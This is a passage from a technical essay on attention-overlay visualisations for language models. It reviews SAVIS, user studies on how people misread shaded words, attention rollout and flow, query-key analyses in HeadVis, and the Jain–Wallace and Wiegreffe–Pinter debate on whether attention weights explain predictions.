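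No colour scale is good for reading exact numbers. The same paper describes experiments in which Ware found that people made errors reading exact values from a scale that varies along a single dimension, such as lightness. It also mentions Pizer's suggestion to show the value when the user hovers over a point, which is easy to add to an overlay.

The legend should show the scores at both ends of the range and list the heads and layers they come from. It should also state that the colour represents attention, because similar highlights can mean something else. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) describes a design that highlights the parts of a source document that provided the information in an answer. Someone used to that design could easily mistake an attention overlay for citations.

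### Long conversations and SAVIS

In a long chat, token-by-token shading becomes a scatter of faint dots. SAVIS, the tool by Seo and colleagues for viewing attention between sentences, instead gives each pair of sentences a single score, which they call inter-sentence attention:

$$\text{ISA}(S_a, S_b) = \max_{l,\,h}\;\; \max_{i \in S_a,\; j \in S_b}\; a_{ij}^{(l,h)}$$

Here $S_a$ and $S_b$ are the two sentences, and $a_{ij}^{(l,h)}$ is the weight from token $i$ to token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. Seo and colleagues take the maximum over layers, then over pairs of tokens, then over heads. Since every step is a maximum, the result is simply the largest weight that any head in any layer gave from a token in one sentence to a token in the other. (The formula in their paper also multiplies the weights by the value vectors, which would give a vector instead of a score, so this is presumably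 a slip.)

SAVIS displays the scores as a grid of coloured dots, one for each pair of sentences. Hovering over a dot shows the two sentences and their score, and the user can then open a token-level view of that pair. For a Wikipedia article of 50 sentences and 2,233 tokens, the sentence grid has 2,500 cells, compared with about 5 million for a token grid.

Seo and colleagues chose the maximum to preserve strong signals from individual heads, but the risk of false alarms is even greater for pairs of sentences than for single tokens. In a model with 1,024 heads, two sentences of 20 tokens each have 409,600 weights between them, and a single high weight gives the pair a high score. In the car example, the colour head would give Ben's sentence a score of 0.65. But if the start token counted as part of Ann's sentence, which comes first, the idle head would give that sentence a score of 0.90.

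Neighbouring sentences also tend to get higher scores. In one case study, a sentence containing the model's rating had a score of 1.0 with the sentence before it, which contained the end of the model's reasoning. Seo and colleagues conclude that the reasoning affected the rating. That may be true, but a head that always attends to the previous token could produce the same score, because the first token of a sentence directly follows the last token of the one before.

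In the case studies, public-relations practitioners used Google's Gemma 7B to rate texts for qualities such as trust and satisfaction. The model's ratings of 100 public comments about the US National Environmental Policy Act were initially right 77.5% of the time. One comment began with "strong support" for the law, but the model rated it 0 for trust, and SAVIS displayed a score of only 0.06 between the opening sentence and the rating. The practitioners changed the prompt so that the model reasoned before it rated, and accuracy rose to 94%. The display may have suggested the change, but prompting a model to reason first often helps anyway, so the improvement doesn't confirm that low attention caused the error.

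The practitioners also used different score thresholds, 0.10 for the comments and 0.25 for a set of 230 Amazon reviews. There seems to be no natural point at which attention between sentences becomes meaningful.

Seo and colleagues then compared several tools with 20 participants, who spent 60 minutes on each dataset looking for errors and revising the prompt. The other tools were BertViz, Vig's line-drawing tool, and Dodrio, a web-based attention viewer. The averages, with comments first and reviews second, were:

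| Display | Errors found | Minutes per error | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 / 1.8 | 46.3 / 42.9 | 83.1% / 83.1% |
| BertViz | 5.3 / 6.1 | 11.5 / 11.6 | 86.3% / 83.7% |
| Dodrio | 6.9 / 7.4 | 8.8 / 8.3 | 87.8% / 84.5% |
| SAVIS | 7.2 / 7.8 | 7.9 / 7.4 | 88.5% / 85.0% |
| SAVIS and BertViz | 8.8 / 9.0 | 8.3 / 7.5 | 91.8% / 87.7% |

The gap between having a display and having none is large, but the differences between the displays are much smaller. On the reviews, SAVIS beat Dodrio by about half a percentage point, or roughly one review out of 230. The paper gives no measure of spread, so it is hard to know how many of these differences are reliable.

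A more serious problem is that the study didn't include a version of SAVIS with shuffled scores as a control. Any tool that splits a long text into sentences and invites people to compare them may help them notice mistakes, even if its colours are random. The study is therefore decent evidence that such displays help people improve prompts, but weak evidence that the attention scores were responsible.

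Google's Sequence Salience also lets people inspect long prompts by sentence or paragraph. When a user clicks part of the output, the tool shades the earlier text that mattered more in a darker colour. The result looks much like an attention overlay, but the scores come from gradients, which estimate how strongly a small change to each token's vector would affect the output.

Tenney and colleagues give an example in which a model recommends a quiche to somebody who can't eat eggs. One line in the prompt's worked examples turns deep purple. The line is a warning that an onion soup contains onions, which the imaginary customer dislikes, but the next line recommends the soup anyway. The developer corrects the example and reruns the prompt. The shading helps the developer find text worth checking, and rerunning the prompt tests whether that text caused the bad recommendation.

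In another example, a model gets a calculation wrong. After the developer removes some annotations from the prompt, the highlights concentrate on the right numbers, but the answer is still wrong.

### How people misread shaded words

Readers may misinterpret the highlighting even if the scores and colours are right. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* by shading words at random. They told 50 crowdworkers that the colours showed which words had mattered to a model that judged whether reviews were positive or negative. Each person rated how important one word in each of 150 short sentences was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7, which gave 7,500 ratings in total.

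The strength of the colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, so people broadly understood the display. But several factors that should have been irrelevant also shifted their ratings. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters, then fell. The rise was probably because longer words have a larger coloured area. At the same shade, "colour" in the question about Ben's car might therefore look more important than "Ben". A tool that sums the scores of word pieces could make this worse, since long words often have more pieces.

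Readers' own opinions also affected their ratings. They gave higher ratings to words with strongly positive or negative meanings, although the colours of those words were as random as the rest. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because a full stop was unlikely to be important. This is a problem for an overlay because a reader who already believes that "blue" produced the answer may see its patch as stronger than it is and dismiss a dark patch on a marker, which makes the display more plausible but no more faithful.

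Ratings also depended on how a word's colour ranked within its sentence. Some participants said they had compared the shades with one another, so people may not read the colours as a fixed scale even if the whole conversation uses one range. Others treated very light colours as no colour, so a linear scale may in effect have a threshold near the shade at which people stop noticing the colour.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment in German with 25 people and a fact-checking task. The effects of word length and sentence length appeared again, but the effect of rank didn't. A third study, with 60 people, replaced the random scores with scores from integrated gradients, a method based on a real model's gradients. Word length and rank both affected the ratings.

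The third study also compared background colour with small bars, which take up the same area for every word. The bars eliminated the effect of word length but not the effect of rank, which Schuff and colleagues had expected them to eliminate. Adjusting the colours to compensate for predicted misreadings removed a drift in the ratings over the session, but replaced the word-length bias with a different one.

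In the 2023 study, Jacovi and colleagues asked 100 people to judge shaded words in Wikipedia sentences and found that how important a word seemed also depended partly on the shading of the words next to it. When two words formed a common phrase, such as "New York", a dark first word could make the second seem more important. When the words were unrelated, a dark neighbour could make a word seem less important by contrast. The direction of these effects varied between random scores and scores from a real model, so a designer can't easily correct for them.

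### Whether people find the shading helpful

The study closest to an attention overlay on ordinary text is small. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), Carvallo, Parra and colleagues asked five medical experts from different specialties to sort research articles by type, such as systematic review or randomised trial. Each expert labelled 200 articles with help from XLNet, a model that suggested a label and gave its probability. The attention scores were averaged over the heads in XLNet's last layer.

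The experts saw each abstract in one of four displays: plain text, text with shaded backgrounds, text with high-scoring words darker, or text with a bar under each word. After each one, they rated how helpful the highlighted words were, from 1 to 5.

The ratings were low. For systematic reviews, the average was 2.58 with background colour and 1.75 with bars. For randomised trials, it was 2.34 with darker words and 1.62 with bars. Bars also scored lowest for broad syntheses (1.57, against 2.32 for background colour) and non-randomised trials (1.63, against 2.09). By contrast, the model's stated probability scored above 4 for every type of article, whatever the display.

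Carvallo and colleagues also used the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about workload, with these average scores:

| Display | Mental demand | Effort | Frustration | Own performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 46.1 | 49.7 | 27.8 | 61.6 |
| Background colour | 37.2 | 42.4 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| Darker words | 49.1 | 54.3 | 43.3 | 50.6 |
| Bars | 48.5 | 56.5 | 49.4 | 59.1 |

Background colour required the least effort, but the experts were less frustrated and happier with their own performance when they had no highlighting. Carvallo and colleagues suggest this was because the experts were used to plain text. With five people and standard deviations mostly above 20, differences of five or ten points could easily be due to chance.

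The result for bars is surprising because visualisation guidelines rate length as easier to read accurately than colour, and because bars were found to remove the word-length bias. People may prefer background colour and still read it less accurately, and Carvallo and colleagues measured only preference. A chat interface could use background colour by default and offer bars or numbers to anyone who wants to compare tokens closely.

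The low ratings for the highlights in this study don't show that every attention display would be equally unhelpful. Five experts produced all 1,000 sets of ratings, so one person's tastes could move the averages. XLNet was a classifier with five possible labels, not a chat model, and it was right about 97% of the time, which left the experts little to investigate. Averaging the last layer may also have missed the useful heads.

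Another result applies even less directly, though it often sounds relevant. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) divided 180 people into nine groups and tested whether explanations helped them predict when a model would be right or wrong. Five groups saw what Akula and Zhu call attention maps and did no better than people who saw no explanation. Groups that learned which concepts had mattered, or what change to the input would have altered the answer, did better.

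However, the model was VGG-16, an older image classifier without transformer attention, and the task was to identify birds. Methods such as gradients produced the heat maps, which were laid over photographs. Akula and Zhu's paper therefore gives evidence that highlighting parts of an input may not improve trust or prediction, but despite its title, it gives none about the attention weights behind "Blue".

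Newer studies with chat models mostly test written explanations and sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used a think-aloud study of ChatGPT users to identify explanations, sources and inconsistencies as features likely to affect how much people rely on an answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) summarises earlier findings that explanations make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. In one study it cites, people who saw responses in isolation rated those with unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones. *Trust Me on This* (2026), which covers systems that retrieve documents before answering, found that people's trust doesn't always match the quality of the response. If convincing shading has the same effect as explanations, a reader who sees "blue" highlighted could become more confident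 in the answer whether or not it is correct.

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) tested a display closer to an overlay. Eighteen computer science undergraduates used a web application with a heat map of how input tokens affected the output of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter language model. The heat map used gradients and ablation instead of attention, and a second model wrote an explanation of it. Participants gave the heat map a median of 3 out of 5 for ease of use, the lowest in the study, and interviews suggested that they found such static pictures confusing. With help from the written explanations, they still answered nearly all the comprehension questions correctly.

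Those explanations could go beyond the data. In an example about the capital of France, the second model wrote that the token "of" had helped connect "capital" to "France" and so led to the correct answer, "Paris". The application's automatic check, which Eidt and Feldhus built to catch false statements about the heat map, marked this claim as verified because the average score of "of" was 0.15, above a threshold of 0.08. The check confirmed only that "of" had a fairly high score, not that it had helped connect the two words.

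## What a highlighted position holds and why a head reads it

An overlay shades a word, but a head reads the vector at that word's position. After the first layer, that vector also carries information from earlier tokens, so dark shading on "car" could mean that the head read the car's colour, which an earlier token gave.

### How "car" can hold "blue"

In "Ben has a blue car", an early head at "car" might attend to "blue" and add the colour to the residual stream at "car". A later head at the end of the prompt can then copy the colour from either position. If it copies the colour from "car", the overlay makes "car" dark and leaves "blue" pale, although the information came from "blue".

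"Ben's" in the question and the full stop after "car" could also hold the colour. The causal mask prevents the "Ben" at the start of the sentence from holding it, because "blue" comes later, so a dark patch there can't mean that the head read the colour from that position.

Real models store information this way. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-2 prompts like "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". They traced the model's choice of a positive or negative next word to nine heads. Some of these heads copy the sentiment of "incredible" and "enjoyed" to the second "movie", and others then read from all three words at the end of the prompt. An overlay for the model's answer could therefore shade the second "movie", even though the word expresses no opinion.

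They also tested this on real one-sentence film reviews. They erased a direction in the model's vectors that separates positive from negative text while the model classified the reviews. Erasing it everywhere removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy, and erasing it only at commas removed 36%, nearly half as much. These are older models with at most 2.8 billion parameters, but the result shows that a darkly highlighted comma isn't necessarily an attention sink.

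A position can also lose information about its own token. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports this for words and names that span several tokens, such as "northeastern", which Llama 2's tokenizer splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". In the early layers of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, the vector at the last token of such a word quickly loses information about that token and the ones before it. A dark patch on "astern" therefore probably has much more to do with the whole word than with those six letters.

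### How much of the word is left

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) measures in two ways how far BERT's vectors drift from their original words. The results seem to conflict at first.

In the first test, Brunner and colleagues tried to identify each input token from the vector at its position. They trained a linear map from the vectors in a given layer back to the input vectors, then picked the closest token in the same text. This recovered 93% of tokens even after the last of BERT's 12 layers. The task was made easier by the short texts, which averaged only 58 tokens and so left few candidates to choose from. A trained map can also recover a token that no head in the model uses.

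The second test measured how sensitive the vector at position $j$ after layer $l$ is to a small change in each input token $i$, as a share of its sensitivity to all of them:

$$c_{ij}^{(l)} = \frac{\left\| \partial x_j^{(l)} / \partial x_i^{(0)} \right\|}{\sum_k \left\| \partial x_j^{(l)} / \partial x_k^{(0)} \right\|}$$

The word written at the position had a surprisingly small share:

| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token had a larger share |
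|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

The two results are compatible because a vector can be mostly context and still contain enough of its own word to identify it. The 10.7% share in the second result is also larger than it looks, since it is about six times the 1.7% each token would get from an even split in a text of 58 tokens. In 70% of positions, the position's own word was still the largest single contributor at the end.

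The rest came mostly from nearby tokens, which contributed more than distant ones at every layer, although the distant tokens' share grew in later layers. So when "car" is shaded, it helps to consider the words around it, starting with "blue".

BERT attends to tokens in both directions, so its percentages don't apply directly to a chat model, where "Ann" at the start of the prompt can draw only on the tokens before it. The last position can draw on every token.

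### Different weights with the same output

Brunner and colleagues also proved that a head's output often doesn't determine its attention weights. The earlier five-token example is large enough to show why. It had value vectors with two entries, and the head's output was (0.40, 2.75). The weights in the fourth column below give exactly the same output:

| Token | Value vector | Actual weight | Alternative weight | Effective attention |
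|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | (0, 0) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| "red" | (4, 0) | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| "Ben" | (1, 1) | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| "blue" | (0, 4) | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| "?" | (1, 0) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The value vector at "Ben" equals a quarter of the one at "red" plus a quarter of the one at "blue". The head could therefore put 0.16 more attention on "Ben" without changing its output, by taking 0.04 from each of the other two and 0.08 from the start token, whose value vector is zero. The highlight on "Ben" would be twice as dark, but the rest of the model would receive the same input.

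In general, an alternative row of attention weights has to match every entry of the output and also sum to 1, which gives one equation per entry plus one more. If there are more tokens than equations, the weights can change and still satisfy every equation. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough change keeps them all positive. Value vectors in Llama 3.1 8B have 128 entries, so an alternative row exists for every prompt longer than 129 tokens.

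Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the row that has no effect on the output and call the remainder effective attention. In the last column of the table, the start token's weight drops to zero and the other weights hardly change. Effective attention and ordinary attention were identical for texts with fewer tokens than the 64 entries in BERT's value vectors, but they diverged as texts got longer. In effective attention, the large peak on BERT's separator token in the middle layers disappeared, which agrees with the result from weighting by vector length.

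Effective attention is awkward to display, though, because its weights can be negative and don't sum to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) raises this objection and proposes a different correction, called efficient attention. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) proposes changing the model instead, by giving value vectors the same dimension as the token embeddings.

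The proof matters less for an overlay than its wording suggests. The head computed one row of weights from its queries and keys, and the tool reads that row, so we know which weights the model used. But it is doubtful that 0.15 measures the size of Ben's contribution, since a weight of 0.31 would give the same output.

### Rollout and flow

If positions hold mixtures, a tool can try to trace each mixture back to the original tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposes two methods for this that need only the attention weights.

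Attention rollout first averages the heads in each layer into one matrix, $W_l$. It then mixes in the identity matrix $I$, because the residual stream also carries each position's own vector forward, and multiplies the layers together:

$$A_l = \tfrac{1}{2} W_l + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

The row of $R$ at the query position has one score for each input token, and those scores sum to 1.

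For example, a two-layer model might process a prompt with the tokens "Ben", "blue", "car" and "?". In layer 1, the attention weights at "car" are 0.10 on "Ben", 0.80 on "blue" and 0.10 on "car" itself, while the other tokens attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the weights at "?" are 0.05 on "Ben", 0.05 on "blue", 0.80 on "car" and 0.10 on "?" itself. Averaging each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix changes the layer 1 row at "car" to 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55, and the layer 2 row at "?" to 0.025, 0.025, 0.40 and 0.55.

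The product is easiest to follow as a sum over paths, which is how *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) writes it out. "Blue" can reach the final "?" along two paths. The direct one contributes 0.025 × 1, and the one through "car" contributes 0.40 × 0.40, so the total is 0.185:

| Token | Layer 2 weight | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ben" | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.075 |
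| "blue" | 0.05 | 0.185 | 0.425 |
| "car" | 0.80 | 0.220 | 0.400 |
| "?" | 0.10 | 0.550 | 0.550 |

The last layer alone makes "car" 16 times as dark as "blue". Rollout brings the two almost level.

Attention flow treats the same numbers as pipe capacities, so a path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. The path through "car" carries 0.40 from "blue", and the direct path adds 0.025. "Blue" therefore scores slightly higher than "car", though the scores no longer sum to 1.

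Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" marker and measured the effect on the probability of the right answer. Across 2,000 sentences, last-layer attention had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. First-layer attention, which is computed before any mixing, did nearly as well at 0.69.

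The improvement was much smaller in a pretrained model. For a compact version of BERT that classified sentiment, the correlation with gradient-based scores was 0.09 for last-layer attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, all too low to be much use.

This may be partly because of what the methods leave out. Rollout ignores value vectors, so it passes 0.40 of "blue" on to "car" whether the head copied the colour or only the fact that an adjective came before. It also ignores the feed-forward layers, which can transform or erase what a head copied. Because it averages the heads, it gives "blue" the same credit even if the layer 2 head copied from "car" only what kind of thing Ben owns. It also assumes an equal split between attention and the residual stream. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge that they make many simplifying assumptions.

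Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on models without a causal mask. They warn that with a causal mask, which chat models use, both methods will favour the first tokens. Attention sinks make this bias much stronger. The figures from Barbero and colleagues imply that heads in Llama 3.1 8B give the start token at least 0.37 of their attention on average. If every position gave it 0.37 in each of the 32 layers, rollout would move 18.5% of the remaining score to the start token per layer, where it would stay, leaving about 0.14% for all the other tokens together. A tool would need to remove the start token before multiplying the layers' attention matrices.

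Both methods also use a lot of memory because they need the rows at every position, not just the last one. For an 8,000-token prompt in the same model, these rows take about 4 GB even after averaging the heads. The running time of flow grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so doubling the prompt makes it take 16 times as long. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its experiments for this reason.

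### Where a head looks and what it copies

Rollout tries to establish what a position contains, but a head rarely uses everything there. Its query and key matrices determine where it looks, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i\, W^Q W^{K\top} x_j^\top, \qquad \text{copied from } j = a_{ij}\; x_j\, W^V W^O$$

Elhage and colleagues call the first part the query-key circuit and the second the output-value circuit, and point out that the two are completely separable. Suppose the vector at "car" contains the word "car", the colour blue and the fact that the car is Ben's. The key matrix could pick out the fact that the car is Ben's, and the value matrix could copy the colour. The overlay would then shade "car", although neither step used the word itself.

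An earlier head can therefore supply information for a later head to copy, and it can also change where the later head attends by changing its queries or keys. Multiplying attention matrices, as rollout does, captures only the copying. In the small attention-only model that Elhage and colleagues examined most closely, earlier heads affected later ones mainly through the keys, and chains of copying had little effect.

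The heads that depended on these keys were induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head at the second A attends to B and raises its probability. It relies on an earlier-layer head that attends to the previous token and has already written "the token before this was A" at B's position. The induction head's query matches that information, and its value and output matrices copy B. This works even on repeated sequences of random tokens. When there is no earlier match, the head attends to the start token and does almost nothing.

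An attention overlay works best here. A dark patch on B correctly suggests that a head found an earlier B and copied it, and Elhage and colleagues say that this explains a fair number of the model's predictions. Such heads are also easy to find. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced displays of more than 36,000 heads from 37 models on Neuronpedia. They used scores for this pattern to find an induction head in Qwen3.5-0.8B. Each time a beetle's Latin name recurs, the head attends to the next part of the name in an earlier mention.

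Even here, the overlay doesn't show why the head attended to B. The first A may be only faintly highlighted, although the match depends on it. Elhage and colleagues warn that anyone who ignored this link would totally misunderstand what the previous-token head is for.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe a way to recover the reason. They break down the vector at each position into features, which are learned directions that researchers label according to the texts that activate them. If feature $f$ has strength $c_f$ and direction $u_f$, the score before scaling is approximately a sum over pairs of features:

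$$q_i \cdot k_j \approx \sum_{f,\,g} c_f(i)\, c_g(j)\; u_f\, W^Q W^{K\top} u_g^\top$$

The largest terms show which information at the query position matched which information at the position the head read. (There are also terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to capture.)

One prompt that Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 3.5 mentions an Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The heads that copied "Sally" attended to it partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of 3% to 10% of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead.

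A second prompt was a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with three options. The model chose B, 1945. Several heads read the tokens of that option because earlier layers had marked them with a "correct answer" feature. Suppressing that feature on B and adding it to another option changed the model's answer. An overlay would accurately show that the heads read option B, but it would look the same if they had read it only because it was in the middle.

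The method explains a score but not the final weight, which also depends on the scores of every other position. Kamath and colleagues have those scores but no automatic way to identify which positions mattered.

### Four heads in HeadVis

Luger and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis in HeadVis. They describe four heads from Claude Haiku 3.5, which range from easy to very hard to interpret.

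The first is an induction head that matches sounds. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The main feature on the query side is an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main feature on the key side is a line break that follows an "ee" sound. The head copies only the line break, as in ordinary induction. A reader who clicked the line break after "gleam" would see the earlier line break shaded and would be right that the head copied it, but the shading wouldn't show that the head found it by rhyme.

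The second head, from an early layer, has three unrelated behaviours. It attends from the second part of a year to the first, between the parts of other split words, and from one line break to the previous one. Only the last relates to the head's known function, measuring line width. Luger and colleagues could see all three behaviours from which tokens attended to which, and the head's queries, keys and outputs fell into three matching clusters. They find attention patterns generally more readable in early layers than in middle layers, so an overlay built from early heads would be easier to interpret, though not necessarily more relevant to the answer.

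This head also shows the risk of naming a head after a few examples. Someone who had seen it only on history texts might label it "years" and then misread it on a poem. Even for years, the head attends strongly only up to 1986, although the tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way. Luger and colleagues found this limit by trying one year after another, because it didn't show up in the patterns or the feature pairs.

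The third head seems to copy whatever earlier layers have marked as relevant, such as the correct option in a multiple-choice question or the next speaker in a dialogue. It had looked specific to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts on which it was most active contained one. Luger and colleagues think this copying is a single general behaviour but aren't fully convinced.

The fourth head attends to the odd one out. From "Madrid" it attends to Messi rather than Modrić, although Modrić played for Real Madrid. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country when one of them didn't. In 98% of these, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the country's own cities. A reader who took the shading as a sign of association would get the relationship backwards.

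In one ordinary text about a trip to Zambia, the same head gave 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from that "a" back to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian non-profit, and had written Zambia-related features at the position of "a". The later head matched those features against features for Ivory Coast. The match did not depend on the word "a" itself, and nobody could have discovered it from the tokens alone.

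To check, Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. Only part of the drop from 0.87 is specific to Zambia, because the median weight for the other 51 African countries they tried was 0.27. That is still more than three times the weight for Zambia, which is good evidence that the head avoids a match, but something about "Ivory" must also have raised the original weight.

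They found the earlier head by ranking every head in the model by the weight it gave to that one pair of tokens. The open-source version of HeadVis doesn't include this function.

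## Whether different weights would give the same output

Brunner and colleagues proved that a head can often produce the same output with different attention weights. Earlier in 2019, Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if very different weights would have led to the same final answer from the model, the actual weights can't explain that answer. Their argument started a long dispute.

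Jain and Wallace give the example of a negative film review. The model gave it a 0.01 probability of being positive, with a dark highlight on "waste", which looks like a good reason for the low score. They then found other attention weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the probability was still 0.01.

The argument has three premises:

1. If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words mattered.
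2. If very different weights would give the same prediction, they explain it as well as the original weights do.
3. In ordinary models, attention agrees only weakly with other measures, and very different weights with the same prediction are easy to find.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept the evidence about weak agreement but reject the second premise for some meanings of "explain". They also object to how Jain and Wallace found the alternative weights.

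Both papers mostly studied small classifiers built on a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary. The network read each text in both directions, so the vector at each word could contain information from the whole text. A single row of attention weights then combined these vectors into one, and a final layer used the result to make a prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles and finding diagnoses in hospital notes. Jain and Wallace also tested question answering and whether one sentence follows from another.

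### Agreement with other importance measures

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients, which Google's Sequence Salience also uses to score words. They used Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of words two measures put in the same order. Tau is 1 if the measures agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half, so a value of 0.38 means agreement on about 69% of pairs.

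| Task | Recurrent model | Averaging model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital notes | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 |

For tasks with two classes, the table gives the average for one of them. In the recurrent model, the agreement between attention and the effect of removing one word at a time was similarly weak.

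In the averaging model, each word's vector depends only on that word. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent model does worse because its vectors mix information from many words, while the heat map assigns each weight to a single word. The comparison slightly favors the averaging model, though, because they held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients. Each word's gradient in that model therefore includes its attention weight as a factor, which makes some agreement between the two automatic.

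Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients aren't a ground truth, and that a long tail of irrelevant words in nearly random order could lower tau. But gradients and word removal agreed much better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, and random ordering should have hurt that comparison too. Attention may still identify the top few words correctly and get the rest in the wrong order, which would matter less to somebody who looks only at the darkest patches.

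### Shuffled and adversarial weights

To test whether different weights would change the prediction, Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the trained model fixed and shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times. For many texts, the median change in the prediction was tiny, even when one word had originally received most of the weight. For the film review, it was 0.006.

They then searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. Their measure of difference, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical rows and 0.69 for rows with no overlap. In the earlier five-token example, swapping the weights on "red" and "blue" gives 0.31. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to 0.69.

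The main exception was notes that the model classified as diabetic. A few words almost certainly indicate diabetes, and moving weight away from them changed the prediction a lot. In notes without such words, moving the weights almost anywhere had little effect on the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that attention weights can't be swapped freely in a trained model, because the part that computes the weights was trained together with the parts that use them, and the model may never produce the replacement weights. Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative weights separately for each text, so they didn't show that any single model would produce all of them. It is unsurprising that they found alternatives, since a two-class model reduces each text to one number and an average film review has 179 weights to adjust.

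Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that attention might provide one explanation among several. If the prompt said twice that Ben's car was blue, either sentence would be enough for the answer, and an overlay that shaded just one would be incomplete but not wrong. This is a good reply if an explanation only has to be plausible, but a weaker one if it has to be faithful, and Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that Jain and Wallace's requirement makes sense under that stricter meaning.

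Neither objection explains why "was" could replace "waste", since nobody would call "was" a second reason to dislike a film.

### Why moving the weights can change so little

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, offer a convincing explanation. In these classifiers, everything after the attention step is linear, so the model's score for a class is a weighted average:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i a_i\, \ell_i$$

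Here $a_i$ is the attention weight on word $i$, and $\ell_i$ is the score the model would give if all the weight were on that word. If the recurrent network has already spread the evidence over the whole text, every $\ell_i$ is about the same, so changing the attention weights barely changes the weighted average.

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether Ben's car is blue, using the weights from the earlier example. The scores below are invented:

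| Token | Weight | Score if evidence is spread out | Score if evidence stays local |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.10 | 3.0 | 0 |
| "red" | 0.05 | 2.9 | −2 |
| "Ben" | 0.15 | 3.1 | 0 |
| "blue" | 0.65 | 3.2 | 5 |
| "?" | 0.05 | 2.9 | 0 |

The probability of "yes" is 0.96 whether the evidence is spread out or stays local. Swapping the attention weights on "red" and "blue" lowers it to 0.95 when the evidence is spread out and to 0.26 when it stays local.

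Real classifiers often resembled the spread-out version. On the news task, putting all the weight on a single word still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.887. Tutek and Šnajder then trained a version whose vectors had to stay close to the original words. The average probability fell to 0.615, while the classifier's F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100, fell only from 95.9 to 95.0. Shuffling the weights lowered the score by 14.6 points in this version, compared with 3.9 in the original. For film reviews, the drop grew from 13.4 points to 43.3.

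When shuffling the weights has no effect, they may still accurately record which positions the model read, because a position can contain information about words other than its own. Tutek and Šnajder also tried deeper networks. With three recurrent layers, shuffling the weights lowered the ordinary film-review model's score by only 1.4 points. They call their results far from conclusive, but the results fit the idea that the more information is mixed between positions, the less it matters which position the model reads.

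### Tests that separate the cases

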